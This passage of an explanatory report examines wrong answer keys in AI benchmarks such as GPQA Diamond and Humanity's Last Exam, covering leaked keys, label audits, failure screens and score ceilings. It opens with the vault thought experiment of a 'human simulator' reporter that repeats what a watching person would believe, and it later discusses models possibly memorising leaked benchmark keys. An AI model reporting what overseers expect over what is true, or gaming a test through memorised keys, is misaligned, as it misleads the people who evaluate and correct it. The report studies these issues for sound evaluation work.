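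At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator converts the system's own information about the vault into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would answer. The two give identical answers as long as people judge the training cases correctly. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there, because a person would believe so.

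If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces those mistakes and the direct translator does not. In the score formula, both have a = 1, but the translator has m = 0 and scores 1 − e, while the simulator has m = 1 and scores 100%. In the chess example, a human simulator would answer "draw" and a direct translator would answer "win".

Christiano and colleagues think there are promising ways to reduce or tolerate labelling errors, for instance by penalising an answer only if people are confident that it is worse than an alternative. They worry more that training could produce a human simulator even from perfect data, because it would score as well as a reporter that answers truthfully. Similarly, on a benchmark whose keys are all correct, a model that predicts what experts would write gets the same score as one that works out the truth.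 The two models' answers differ only on questions that experts get wrong.

The vault is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that any current model works like a human simulator. It also applies only to predictable mistakes. Counting 1 as a prime number is a common error, so a model could learn from other people's writing to expect it in a key. But if a key writer means to mark option B and accidentally marks C, the model has nothing to learn that error from unless the key has leaked.

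The second explanation is that the keys leaked. If a model's training data contained the benchmark, the model may have memorised the false keys along with the true ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found what looks like a case of this among reward models. On preference benchmarks, where the task is to pick the best of two or more replies, Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers.

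The model had trained on 40 million pairs of replies drawn from public collections, which overlap with the sources of these benchmarks. But its developers could also have got this result without any leak, by choosing data and model versions that did well on the benchmark. Land and Bikel say it is impossible to tell from the responses alone which explanation is right. A language model judged which labels were wrong, so some of the supposed errors may not be errors.

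A third explanation, which requires neither a misconception nor a leak, is that an honest test-taker can match the key on some flawed items by guessing. The ceiling of 1 − e is valid only if a true answer never matches a wrong key, which is correct for false keys but not for every kind of key error. If none of the four options is right, a blind guess will still match the key a quarter of the time, and someone who can rule out two absurd options will match it half the time. Suppose 4 of the 10 flawed items in the 198-item test have no right option. A person who answers every sound question correctly and rules out two options on each of those four can expect 2 extra points, for a total of 190.

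Finally, auditors may have counted too many keys as wrong. If only 6 of the 10 disputed keys are wrong, the error ceiling is 192, and a score of 190 is below it. This risk is greatest when auditors rely on an automatic method to find suspicious items. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag likely errors in ten datasets and then asked people to check them. On average, the reviewers confirmed only 51% of the flagged labels as errors, so counting every flag would have roughly doubled the estimate.

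### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct check is to correct the keys and score the same answers again. The evaluator has to count the points gained and lost separately, because the change in the total shows only the difference between them. Suppose a model scored 190 points by answering every sound item correctly and matching two of the 10 wrong keys. If it gave the true answer on the other eight, it gains eight points on the corrected test and loses two, so its score rises to 196.

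In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers against the old and corrected labels of a test in which a model chooses the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Lexicographers had changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no good answer. Switching to the new labels on those 211 items would lower the score of a model that had memorised the old ones and raise the score of one that had already chosen the right senses.

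Even a large gain on those items would be weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks, because a panel of models had selected the items for the lexicographers to review. If the models gave the same wrong answer as the key, because they had memorised it or learned the misconception behind it, the item was less likely to reach the lexicographers. Auditing a random sample of items, including those on which every model matches the key, would be a fairer test. Strong models do sometimes lose points when a key is corrected. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of a set of difficult images, the best model lost 13% of its original successes on one subset.

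Another check is to compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance. A model that picks the true answer to four-option items 97% of the time, and otherwise picks at random from the three wrong options, will match a false key 1% of the time. Over 10 items with false keys, the probability of two or more matches is about 0.4%, so two matches would seem to be strong evidence of copied mistakes.

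But wrong keys are probably more common on hard or badly worded questions, where the model is also more likely to be wrong. If its accuracy on such items is 70%, it matches each false key 10% of the time, and the probability of at least two matches in 10 rises to 26%. The right comparison is therefore with other models of similar ability on the same items, as in Land and Bikel's audit, but even that cannot show why one model stands out.

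An evaluator can distinguish leaked keys from shared misconceptions by looking at the kinds of mistakes the model matched. A model that repeatedly matches keys with typing errors has probably seen them, because no misconception leads to a typing error. A model that matches only keys that reflect well-known misconceptions should make the same mistakes on new questions about the same topics, which a leaked key could not explain. For items with no right option, the evaluator can add the missing answer and ask again. To check for overcounting, a second group of reviewers can judge the disputed items without knowing the first group's decisions.

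### How much rankings change

The 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues brought wide attention to wrong labels in test sets. It covered ten long-used datasets of images, text and sound, most of them much simpler than today's question sets. An algorithm flagged items where a trained model's confident prediction contradicted the label. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item (only a sample in the two largest datasets), and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

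On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, which contains quick sketches by members of the public. ImageNet, the most influential image benchmark of its time, had a rate of 5.83%. These were minimum estimates because the crowdworkers saw only what the algorithm had flagged. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they disagreed with 16% of the labels, which suggests that the true rate was closer to 20%. Many of those pictures showed more than one object, so their labels were incomplete rather than false.

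The ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed when the researchers corrected or removed the faulty labels, although the paper's title says that label errors "destabilize" benchmarks. The ranking changed greatly only on the mislabelled pictures alone. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last place to first. The larger models had matched the wrong labels more often, perhaps because they had learned the labellers' habits from the training set, which people had labelled in the same way.

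This is the same reversal as in the table above, but e was too small for it to show in the total. The pictures with a clear corrected label made up 2.9% of the test. Northcutt and colleagues simulated noisier tests by removing correctly labelled pictures, and found that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 once that share reached 9%. They had to remove about 70% of the correctly labelled pictures to reach it.

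The reversal on the mislabelled pictures may also be partly due to how they were chosen. For ImageNet, the algorithm relied on ResNet-50's predictions, and a picture counted as correctable only if the crowdworkers preferred another label, usually the one ResNet-50 had predicted. This selection would be expected to favour ResNet-50, which rose to second place on the corrected labels. ResNet-18 has a similar design, so it may have benefited too.

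More recent audits also find that corrections change scores more than rankings. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, while the order of the models changed less. This follows from the score formula if strong models mostly give true answers on the flawed items, because correcting the keys then raises all of their scores by similar amounts.

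The exception is among the top models, whose scores can differ by less than the share of wrong keys. Philippov and colleagues argue that label errors can decide the order of models that score within a point of each other. But correcting the labels on their test did not produce a clear winner. The best model scored 95.6%, and the leading models from the top three developers were still too close for a paired comparison to separate.

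## GPQA: science questions checked by experts

David Rein and his colleagues at New York University released GPQA in November 2023. They tried to catch wrong answer keys before publication by paying experts to answer each other's questions. They wanted questions that a specialist could answer but that other highly educated people could not, even with a search engine, which is why the name includes "Google-proof".

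### Writing and checking the questions

The makers took each question through five steps:

1. An expert in biology, physics or chemistry wrote a question with four options and marked the correct one.
2. Another expert in the same field answered it and commented on it.
3. The writer revised the question.
4. A new expert in the field answered the revised version.
5. Three non-experts, who were specialists in other fields, answered it with access to the web.

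There was only one round of revision, so if the last expert found a fault, the writer did not fix it.

In his NYU post, Rein puts the cost at about $120,000, not counting his own salary, and the average pay at almost $100 an hour. He roughly estimates two hours of work per question: 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each of the two expert validators and 20 for each of the three non-experts. The non-experts actually spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, because they were interested and earned large bonuses for correct answers. Rein adds that real experts are hard to recruit because most already have good jobs.

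The full GPQA collection, called the extended set, has 546 questions. The main set contains 448 of these, and GPQA Diamond contains 198. A question could enter Diamond if both expert validators chose the marked answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Vals AI also lists the condition that at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly.

### How people scored

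Blind guessing on four options gives 25%. The human scores are:

| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert validators in their own field | Extended set | 65% |
| The same validators, discounting mistakes they recognised | Extended set | 74% |
| Non-experts with web access | Extended set | 34% |
| PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | about 70% |

The 74% figure is an adjusted version of the 65% that validators actually scored. Rein and his colleagues read all the validators' responses and found that in a quarter of the cases where a validator disagreed with the key, the validator admitted or described a mistake of their own. They added these cases, about 9% (a quarter of 35%), to the 65%. The adjustment is reasonable, though an expert who learns that their answer differs from the marked one may be too quick to blame themselves.

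The validators' score on Diamond alone would not be a fair baseline, because their answers decided which questions went into it. At least one of the two validators matched the key on every Diamond item, so their average score cannot fall below 50%. If both had matched the key on every item, they would score 100%. Selecting questions this way would have the same effect even if the keys were random letters. It also lowers the non-experts' score, which cannot exceed 33% because at most one in three of them matched the key on any item.

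OpenAI avoided this by recruiting new people. In 2024 it asked experts with PhDs to answer Diamond questions, and reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that its model o1 was the first model to beat them. OpenAI has since given the expert baseline as 70%. In the text of the announcement, the company did not state how many experts took part, how long they had, or whether each answered only questions in their own field. The last detail could matter a lot because, as Rein points out, even experts in the same subfield can know different things.

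The claim that o1 had overtaken the experts was also weaker than it sounded. OpenAI measured o1 at 77.3%, but Vals AI lists it at 73.2%, about six questions above the experts' 70%. A lead that small on 198 questions could be due to chance. By subject, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without the experts' scores by subject, nobody can tell whether it beat the chemists. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD holder in all respects.

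From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* cites the non-experts' 34% to argue that if intelligent generalists cannot solve the questions, GPQA tests highly specific expertise, and a high score is no evidence of above-human reasoning. Models do have an advantage in expertise, since they have read widely in all three fields. But the difference between o1 and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, suggests that reasoning matters too. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and it scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics but less than 8 points higher in biology. GPQA seems to measure a mixture of knowledge and reasoning that varies by subject.

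### Rein's estimate of the ceiling

Rein replied to the critics on Twitter that GPQA probably contained many more faulty questions, perhaps up to a third of the extended set. He treated expert agreement as an estimate of the share of questions with a single objective answer. Agreement was 65%, so up to 35% of the questions could be flawed. Adjusting for recognised mistakes lowers that limit to 26%.

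Rein thinks the benchmark is still useful despite this. Up to about 74%, a rising score on the extended set should show that a model is getting better at science, provided that models learn to answer the sound questions before they match the keys of flawed ones. Above that, evaluators should stop comparing models or interpret the differences in another way. Rein worries more about validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers care about. He argues that benchmarks built from internet data or with the help of models often have higher expert agreement but are less valid.

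Rein puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%. The selection rule, taken at face value, implies that every question is sound, but two validators can agree with a key for the wrong reason. He guesses that such false agreement is rare but has no measurement to support this. The only way he can think of to get one is to have the writers and validators discuss each question together.

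A rough calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose that three quarters of the extended set is sound, and that a validator answers 80% of the sound questions correctly and matches the keys of flawed ones only by luck, 25% of the time. Overall agreement is then 66%, close to the real figure. Both validators match the key on

0.75 × 0.8² + 0.25 × 0.25² = 0.480 + 0.016

of the questions, or about 50%. The flawed ones make up 3% of these, which would be 6 items in a set of 198.

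Now suppose that validators often share the writers' misconceptions and match flawed keys 60% of the time. For overall agreement to stay at 65%, they must answer only two thirds of the sound questions correctly. Of the questions on which both validators match the key, 21% are then flawed, or 42 of 198. Both calculations ignore the non-experts and the items admitted despite one validator's recognised mistake. The validators' 65% agreement is therefore consistent with either a nearly clean Diamond set or a badly flawed one.

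The scores of later models give some further evidence that more than 74% of Diamond is sound. If only 74% were, there would be about 147 sound items and 51 flawed ones. The best models now match 190 answer keys, so they would have to match at least 43 of the 51 flawed ones. Blind guessing would match about 13.

Rein attributes scores well above the ceiling to models becoming better at predicting question writers' mistakes. He considers this a useful skill, since understanding other people's mistakes matters in many kinds of work. But 43 out of 51 would be a remarkable success rate, especially for mistakes that follow no pattern. The questions are public, so models may have learned some of the keys in training. It is also possible that few of the keys are wrong, or that most of the flawed questions, like the one that started the argument, have a fault that does not change the answer.

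### A flawed question with a recognisable answer

The question is about a qubit passing through a depolarizing channel. The last expert to review it objected to its wording, but the question had already been through its only revision, so the wording stayed.

The physicist who later told Rein that the marked answer was recognisable had relied on two general conditions. The formula for the new state must be linear in ρ, the matrix that describes the qubit before the noise, and it must satisfy completeness, which keeps the total probability at 1. In an invented example, every option gives ρ the weight 1 − p and adds three error terms. If each error term has the weight p/3, the weights add up to 1, but if each has the weight p/2, they add up to 1 + p/2 and the option is impossible. A solver who checks the options this way may not need the printed operators.

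The multiple-choice format let this solver use physics to rule out impossible options, without predicting anyone's mistake. A score above Rein's estimated ceiling can therefore come partly from ordinary skill in the subject.

Even the correction to this question is doubtful. In the NYU post, Rein writes that the coefficient of the first operator should be √(3/4 − 3p/4), not √(1 − 3p/4). If p is the strength of the noise, as it usually is, then p = 0 should leave the qubit unchanged, which requires a coefficient of 1. The formula Rein rejects gives 1, and the one he recommends gives about 0.87. In the textbook version of this channel, the other three operators each have the coefficient √(p/4). The squares of all four coefficients then add up to 1 with the rejected formula, as completeness requires, but to 3/4 with the recommended one. Rein may have swapped the two formulas, but anyone who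 edited the question to match his post would end up with the wrong coefficient.

### Scores since 2023

Model scores on GPQA have more than doubled in three years. The last column converts each score into questions missed out of 198.

| Model | Date of score | Score | Questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 39% | 121 |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 50.6% | 98 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 77.3% | 45 |
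| GPT-5.2 | Late 2025 | 92% | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.0% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 96.4% | 7 |

GPQA's makers measured the 39% for GPT-4, and the next four figures are OpenAI's. Vellum, an AI software company, reports the 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra in its review of OpenAI's launch results. The score for Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, appears in LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page that collects benchmark results. It comes from a run that Epoch AI started on October 13, 2026. Vals AI's archived leaderboard, which has a top score of 95.45%, includes neither GPT-6 Astra nor Gemini 4 Argon.

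Developers' published GPQA scores have held up well when checked, even though developers have an interest in high scores. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found no significant differences, with a largest gap of 2.8 points. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. For GPT-6 Astra, LLM Reference lists an Epoch AI score of 95.8%, almost the same as OpenAI's.

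The number of missed questions is sometimes an average. GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.20% on the Vals AI leaderboard corresponds to 188.5 correct answers out of 198, which is possible only if the score combines more than one run. The model must have matched at least one key in one run and missed it in another, so a model may miss slightly different questions each time it is run.

### What the remaining mismatches could be

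Questions may be faulty if several models agree with each other but not with the key. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve the 198 Diamond questions independently. On six questions, all four models gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong.

| Subject of the question | The models' answer | Key | Likely reason for the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
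| Titration | pH 4.26 at 25% and 8.52 at equivalence | 4.26; 8.52 | Grader error |
| Physics, several statements to select | 1, 2, and 4 | 1, 2, 4 | Grader error |
| Enthalpy of formation | 1900 kJ/mol | 11.44 kJ/g | Different units |
| Absorption line from a distant source | The 21 cm hydrogen line | Cold atomic interstellar gas | Perhaps only a difference in description |
| Revolutions in a synchrocyclotron | 2,500 | 3,536 | Probably a model error |
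| Fluorinated molecule | The right product without its stereochemistry | The product with its stereochemistry | Incomplete answer |

Liu dismisses the first two as grading artefacts and counts the other four as real errors that the models share. Counting the enthalpy answer as an error is too harsh, because the two values describe the same amount of energy for a compound with a molar mass of about 166 grams per mole. The models only used a different unit.

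The absorption line is less clear. Hydrogen's 21 cm line has an energy of about 5.9 µeV at its source, and the expansion of the universe could reduce this to the 3.9 µeV in the question. Cold atomic gas absorbs at this line. The models therefore seem to have identified the line correctly, but whether they deserved the point depends on what they concluded about the gas.

The particle accelerator question looks like a real mistake. The key is √2 times the models' answer, as it would be if the protons crossed the gap when the voltage was at 71% of its peak. The models may have used the full voltage at every crossing.

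These six are probably not the questions that the best models miss on the usual test. Liu describes the grading of GPQA as a comparison of option letters, but the answers he quotes are written in words and numbers. The panel's majority answer was right on only 36.9% of the questions, while Vals AI reports scores of about 86% and 84% for two of the panel's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The models most likely answered without seeing the four options. If they had seen options in kilojoules per gram, they would have had an obvious reason to convert the enthalpy. The four models were unanimous on only about 26 questions, so the grader rejected nearly a quarter of their unanimous answers.

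Two audits have checked the keys more directly, but neither is strong evidence. *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (January 2026), by an independent researcher, claims that at least 26% of Diamond is defective. It relies on language models as judges, calculations in Python and the researcher's own review. By the same arithmetic as before, a 26% defect rate would mean that the best models had to match the keys of more than 40 defective items. Many of these items may have real faults, such as missing parameters, that leave the marked answer recognisable.

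Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises an unnamed researcher's audit of GPQA and two other benchmarks. The researcher found up to 12% of the questions broken, and top models scored about 98% on the cleaned versions. According to the summary, the broken questions explain why models seemed stuck at 92–93% on GPQA Diamond. Models have since reached 96% on the original set, so 92–93% was not a fixed limit. The 98% is hard to interpret because removing questions that models miss raises their scores even if the answer keys are correct.

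A review by specialists in the relevant subfields would be more convincing, and it would not cost much. At GPQA's rate of pay, three experts could each spend a full working day on each of ten disputed questions for about $24,000, a fifth of the original budget.

### From 39% to 96%

GPT-4 initially scored 39%, only slightly above the non-experts' 34%. The comparison is rough because the non-experts' figure is for the extended set, but current leading models all score far above it. Individual experts are a more useful comparison for models at 96%.

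GPT-6 Astra scored 26 percentage points higher than OpenAI's PhD holders, a difference of about 51 questions. Wrong keys cannot plausibly explain this gap, because even if 26% of the keys were wrong, the model would have had to match practically all of them and the experts none. More time would probably have helped the experts, since the original validators recognised a quarter of their disagreements with the key as their own mistakes. If the same were true of OpenAI's experts, careful checking would have raised their score from 70% to about 78%, still far below the model's. Contamination is harder to rule out because the questions are public. The best test would be a new set of questions written in the same way.

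None of these baselines comes from a panel of experts who discuss each question, so how models compare with such a panel is still unknown. A panel could score considerably higher than 70%.

The last few mismatches barely help even in comparing models, and Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May 2026. If 6 of the 198 keys are wrong, as in the more optimistic calculation above, someone who answered every question correctly would score 192, only one or two points more than the best models already do.

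## Humanity's Last Exam: selecting hard questions collects wrong keys

GPQA paid experts to answer each question before accepting it. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tested questions on AI models first. A question could go forward only if leading models failed to give the answer in its key. This kind of selection rule, a failure screen, is a cheap way to build a test that current models can't pass, but it also keeps questions that the models "fail" only because the key is wrong.

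### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Contributors entered each question and its key on a website, which gave the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Two more OpenAI models also tried the questions without images. An exact-match question passed this screen if no model's answer matched the key. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model's answer did, since that model might have guessed.

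GPT-4o also graded the answers, so questions could pass the screen because of grading errors too. The organisers warned reviewers that the automatic comparison sometimes rejected a correct answer, and asked them to check that the models had really been wrong.

The website logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, about 6,000 of these became candidates after the first round of review. From the candidates, organisers and trained reviewers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set, which they kept back to detect models that had merely learned the public set.

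After publication, the organisers opened a bug bounty that invited the public to report wrong keys and serious mistakes in the questions. They checked each report by hand and consulted the question's writer when necessary.

They also removed questions that were too easy to look up, by searching for those where a model matched the key with web search but not without it. This could remove a sound question whose answer is online, but it would usually keep a question with a false key, because a model that found the true answer would not match the key. The step was therefore another failure screen, though probably a weak one.

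### What the reviewers checked

Each question received one to three first-round reviews from people with graduate degrees in the field. Their main job was to help contributors write precise, difficult questions with a single objective answer. They also saw the contributor's solution. The organisers told them to check whether the answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question", but did not expect them to verify the solution if that would take more than five minutes. They estimated that an average review would take three to five minutes.

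In five minutes, a specialist can spot a vague question or an absurd answer, but usually can't solve a research-level problem. An HLE reviewer who doubted a key could mark the question "unsure", but someone who reads a plausible solution instead of working out their own may see no reason to doubt it. In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers from the first round read the earlier feedback and graded the questions again. They did not have to solve the questions either, unlike GPQA's validators, who had to choose an answer themselves.

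One of the first-round instructions may have let in more wrong keys. Reviewers could accept a question below graduate level if the model had failed to answer it. But when several leading models all fail an easy question, a wrong key is a likely cause. The second-round rubric gave a low grade to easy questions that models got wrong, which should have removed some of the questions with wrong keys.

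The organisers acknowledge that reviewers often did not verify the solutions, and give this as their reason for opening the bug bounty.

### How the screen concentrates wrong keys

A screen that keeps only the questions models fail is much more likely to keep a question with a false key than a sound one. It keeps a sound question only if the models get it wrong, but it keeps one with a false key unless they repeat the key writer's mistake, because even a correct answer is marked wrong.

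Suppose contributors submit N questions, of which a share π have wrong keys. The screen lets through a share c of the questions with wrong keys and a share f of all questions. The survivors then include πcN wrong keys among fN questions, so the share of wrong keys after the screen is

θ = πc / f.

The share rises whenever c is larger than f, that is, whenever wrong keys survive more often than questions in general.

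As an illustration, suppose that each of HLE's 70,000 attempts was a separate question, that 5% of the keys were wrong, and that 95% of these survived. There would be 3,500 wrong keys before the screen and 3,325 after it. With 13,000 survivors in all,

θ = 0.05 × 0.95 / (13,000 / 70,000) ≈ 26%.

The screen would have raised the share of wrong keys from one in twenty to about one in four, without anyone making another mistake.

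The 5% and 95% are invented, and one question could account for several attempts because contributors could revise it and try again. If they tried each question twice on average, there were only 35,000 questions, and θ falls to about 13%. But every revision is also another chance to introduce a mistake. A contributor who accidentally makes the key wrong on the third try will see all the models fail and may think the question has become hard enough.

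Better models make the problem worse. In the illustration, about 15% of the sound questions survive. If the models had solved 95% of the sound questions, only 3,325 sound questions would have survived, and half of all surviving questions would have had wrong keys.

Human review can lower the share of wrong keys again. To reduce it from 26% to 15%, for example, reviewers would have to accept sound questions about twice as often as those with wrong keys. If they accepted both equally often, the share would stay at 26% in the finished exam.

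### An experiment with mislabelled images

Measuring this effect requires a large set of items whose wrong keys are already known. ImageNet comes close, because two groups have had people relabel its 50,000 validation images. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo of Meta used 103 image classifiers to select images where their predictions failed to match the original label, then counted how many of those labels were wrong. A label counted as wrong if the new annotators had not found the labeled kind of object in the image.

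| Images kept | Share of all images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

The strictest screen left 1,892 images. Only 11% of those with a clear annotation were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the models could name, the kind a benchmark builder would want. Most of the rest had wrong labels, and many others showed several objects.

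Solving the formula for c, the share of wrong labels that survive a screen, gives about 63% for ResNet-50 alone and 21% for all 66 classifiers. The 66-classifier screen removed most of the wrong labels because at least one classifier gave the same wrong label, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survived it. In HLE, c may be higher than 21%, because the screen used only four to six models and a model is unlikely to match a wrong number or formula by accident.

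Across different screens, halving the number of surviving images multiplied the share with wrong labels by about 1.4. Guo fitted a curve to the main group of classifiers and used it to predict the results for two other groups, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. The curve was less accurate on new images. For a newer version of ImageNet's validation set, it predicted that 46% of the images all 66 classifiers missed would have wrong labels, but 67% did.

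Selecting hard items can collect wrong labels even when the starting set is clean. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, only 0.8% of the test labels disagree with most human viewers. But the best classifiers make so few real mistakes on it that when they disagree with a label, the label is usually wrong. In one case, 7 of the 13 images left after screening were mislabelled.

Guo also tested VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures that is closer to an exam. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the key. Fewer than half of the ten gave that answer for 19% of all the questions, but for 66% of the questions that six models all failed. People disagreed most about these keys, which doesn't necessarily make them wrong.

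### When a failure screen does less harm

ImageNet-A is an exception. Its makers kept photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, then had people select clear pictures of single objects. An annotator who labelled a sample for Guo without seeing the models' answers found 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The uncertainty is large because the annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 images.

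Part of the explanation is that the classifiers could choose from only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Guo applied the same rule to ImageNet's validation images, 2.3% survived and 24% of those had wrong labels, far below the 60% that the curve predicted. With all 1,000 classes allowed, three times as many images survived (6.9%), but the share with wrong labels was about the same (28%). When the right class is not on the list, a classifier may choose the false label instead.

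The same could happen in a multiple-choice exam if the true answer is not among the options. But most of HLE's questions are exact-match, so a model can give any answer.

Having people check the questions that pass the screen may also help. AdVQA, another set of questions about pictures, consists of questions that fooled models, but it has fewer disputed answers than VQA v2 (10.5% versus 19.2%). Guo suggests this is because its makers removed questions that annotators judged invalid. HLE's organisers also had people review the questions that passed the screen, but mainly for difficulty and clarity.

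Wrong labels had little effect on model rankings on ImageNet-Hard, the set of difficult images that Guo also audited. About half of the set comes from ImageNet. When Guo accepted only the classes that the new annotators had found in that half, the best model gained one percentage point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

These results do not give an error rate for HLE, since its questions and the models tested on it are very different. Guo lists a companion study on the answer keys of text benchmarks as a manuscript in preparation.

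### What the audits of HLE found

The organisers audited the exam before release. In the first round, auditors worked through a sample of questions, and the questions' writers could reply to objections. The organisers then looked for patterns in the faulty questions, such as rounded numbers or contributors with low acceptance rates, and removed or revised similar questions elsewhere. A second audit on a new sample gave an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%.

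The preprint of their paper describes this audit as using samples of 300 questions and expert reviewers from leading universities. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, instead describes samples of 200 and students from top universities. Both report a rate of 15.4%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions in a sample of either size. With either sample size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% or 11% to 20%.

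In July 2025, Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues at FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI systems for science, published a much higher figure in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. They found that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The 3.7 points appear to be one standard error, which would fit a sample of about 150 questions and give a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 36%. By the usual formula, a 95% interval of ±3.7 points would require nearly 600 questions, more than HLE has in these subjects.

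The organisers responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. With several reviewers per question and a reply from the question's writer, the disagreement rate was about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, not far from FutureHouse's figure, when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as faulty.

A 2026 study judged 16 of 99 physics reference answers (16%, 95% confidence interval about 9% to 23%) to be unphysical or incorrect.

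The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each item's question, key and solution, and several models tried to answer it up to eight times. A team at Alibaba made the final decisions and approved 668 items without changes. For items that looked repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and the Alibaba team settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised items. The team could not establish whether the remaining 689 were valid.

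Fewer than 1,143 keys were false, because many revisions corrected only the written solution, which does not affect scores, and others repaired notation or missing information in the question. The study's test results allow an estimate of the share of text-only items whose question or key changed. After the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by 29.94 points on those items and by 7.78 points on the whole text-only exam. If all of the exam-wide gain came from the changed items, they make up 7.78/29.94, or 26%, of the text-only exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the comparison, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

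This figure matches the 26% in the earlier illustration by coincidence. It is not an exact error rate, because it includes repairs to questions whose keys were correct and leaves out any wrong keys among the 689 unresolved items.

### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share | Error ceiling if every fault is a false key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Sample of the whole exam | Experts disagreed with the key after the writer could reply | 15.4% | 85% |
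| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | The same | 18% | 82% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagreed | 25% | 75% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | The answer conflicted with published research | 29% | 71% |
| Physics study | 99 physics answers | The answer was unphysical or incorrect | 16% | 84% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | The question or key needed a change | about 26% | 74% |

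Some of the differences come from the subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, so an error rate for chemistry and biology does not describe the whole exam. The organisers also note that experts disagree more often in medicine and health.

Even within the same subjects, the error rate depends on the rules for settling disagreements, as the organisers' figures of 18% and 25% show. The organisers report cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the key. A lone reviewer could easily have marked such a key as wrong. But giving the writer a chance to reply could also lower the error rate, because writers have a stake in defending their questions and may know more about a narrow topic than the reviewer. Neither rule would reveal a mistake that the writer and all the reviewers share.

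The organisers also defend some keys that published research doesn't support. Contributors could use results from their own unpublished experiments, which outsiders can't check. In some multiple-choice questions, the key is only the most plausible option, so the organisers can reasonably defend it even if a critic reasonably calls it false.

The corrections themselves can be debatable. One computer science question in *HLE-Verified* concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes the next piece of text, and a target model accepts it with a probability of

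min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models assign to that piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers when the same model runs in the two roles. The Alibaba team changed it to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. An engineer who has watched such a system reject its own proposals might prefer the original key.

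Other corrections are clearer. In a physics question about an exciton (an electron bound to the hole it leaves behind), the original solution confused three different energies and gave a negative value where only a positive one made sense.

### Corrected questions were often easier

Questions that pass a failure screen because their keys are wrong may not be hard. The scores from *HLE-Verified* fit this explanation. After the corrections, Grok 4.1 got 43% of the changed items right, compared with about 24% of the rest of the exam, a figure calculated from its total score. For GPT-5.2, the corresponding figures are 52% and 40%. All seven models did better on the changed items than on the rest, although Gemini 3 Pro's advantage was only about one point.

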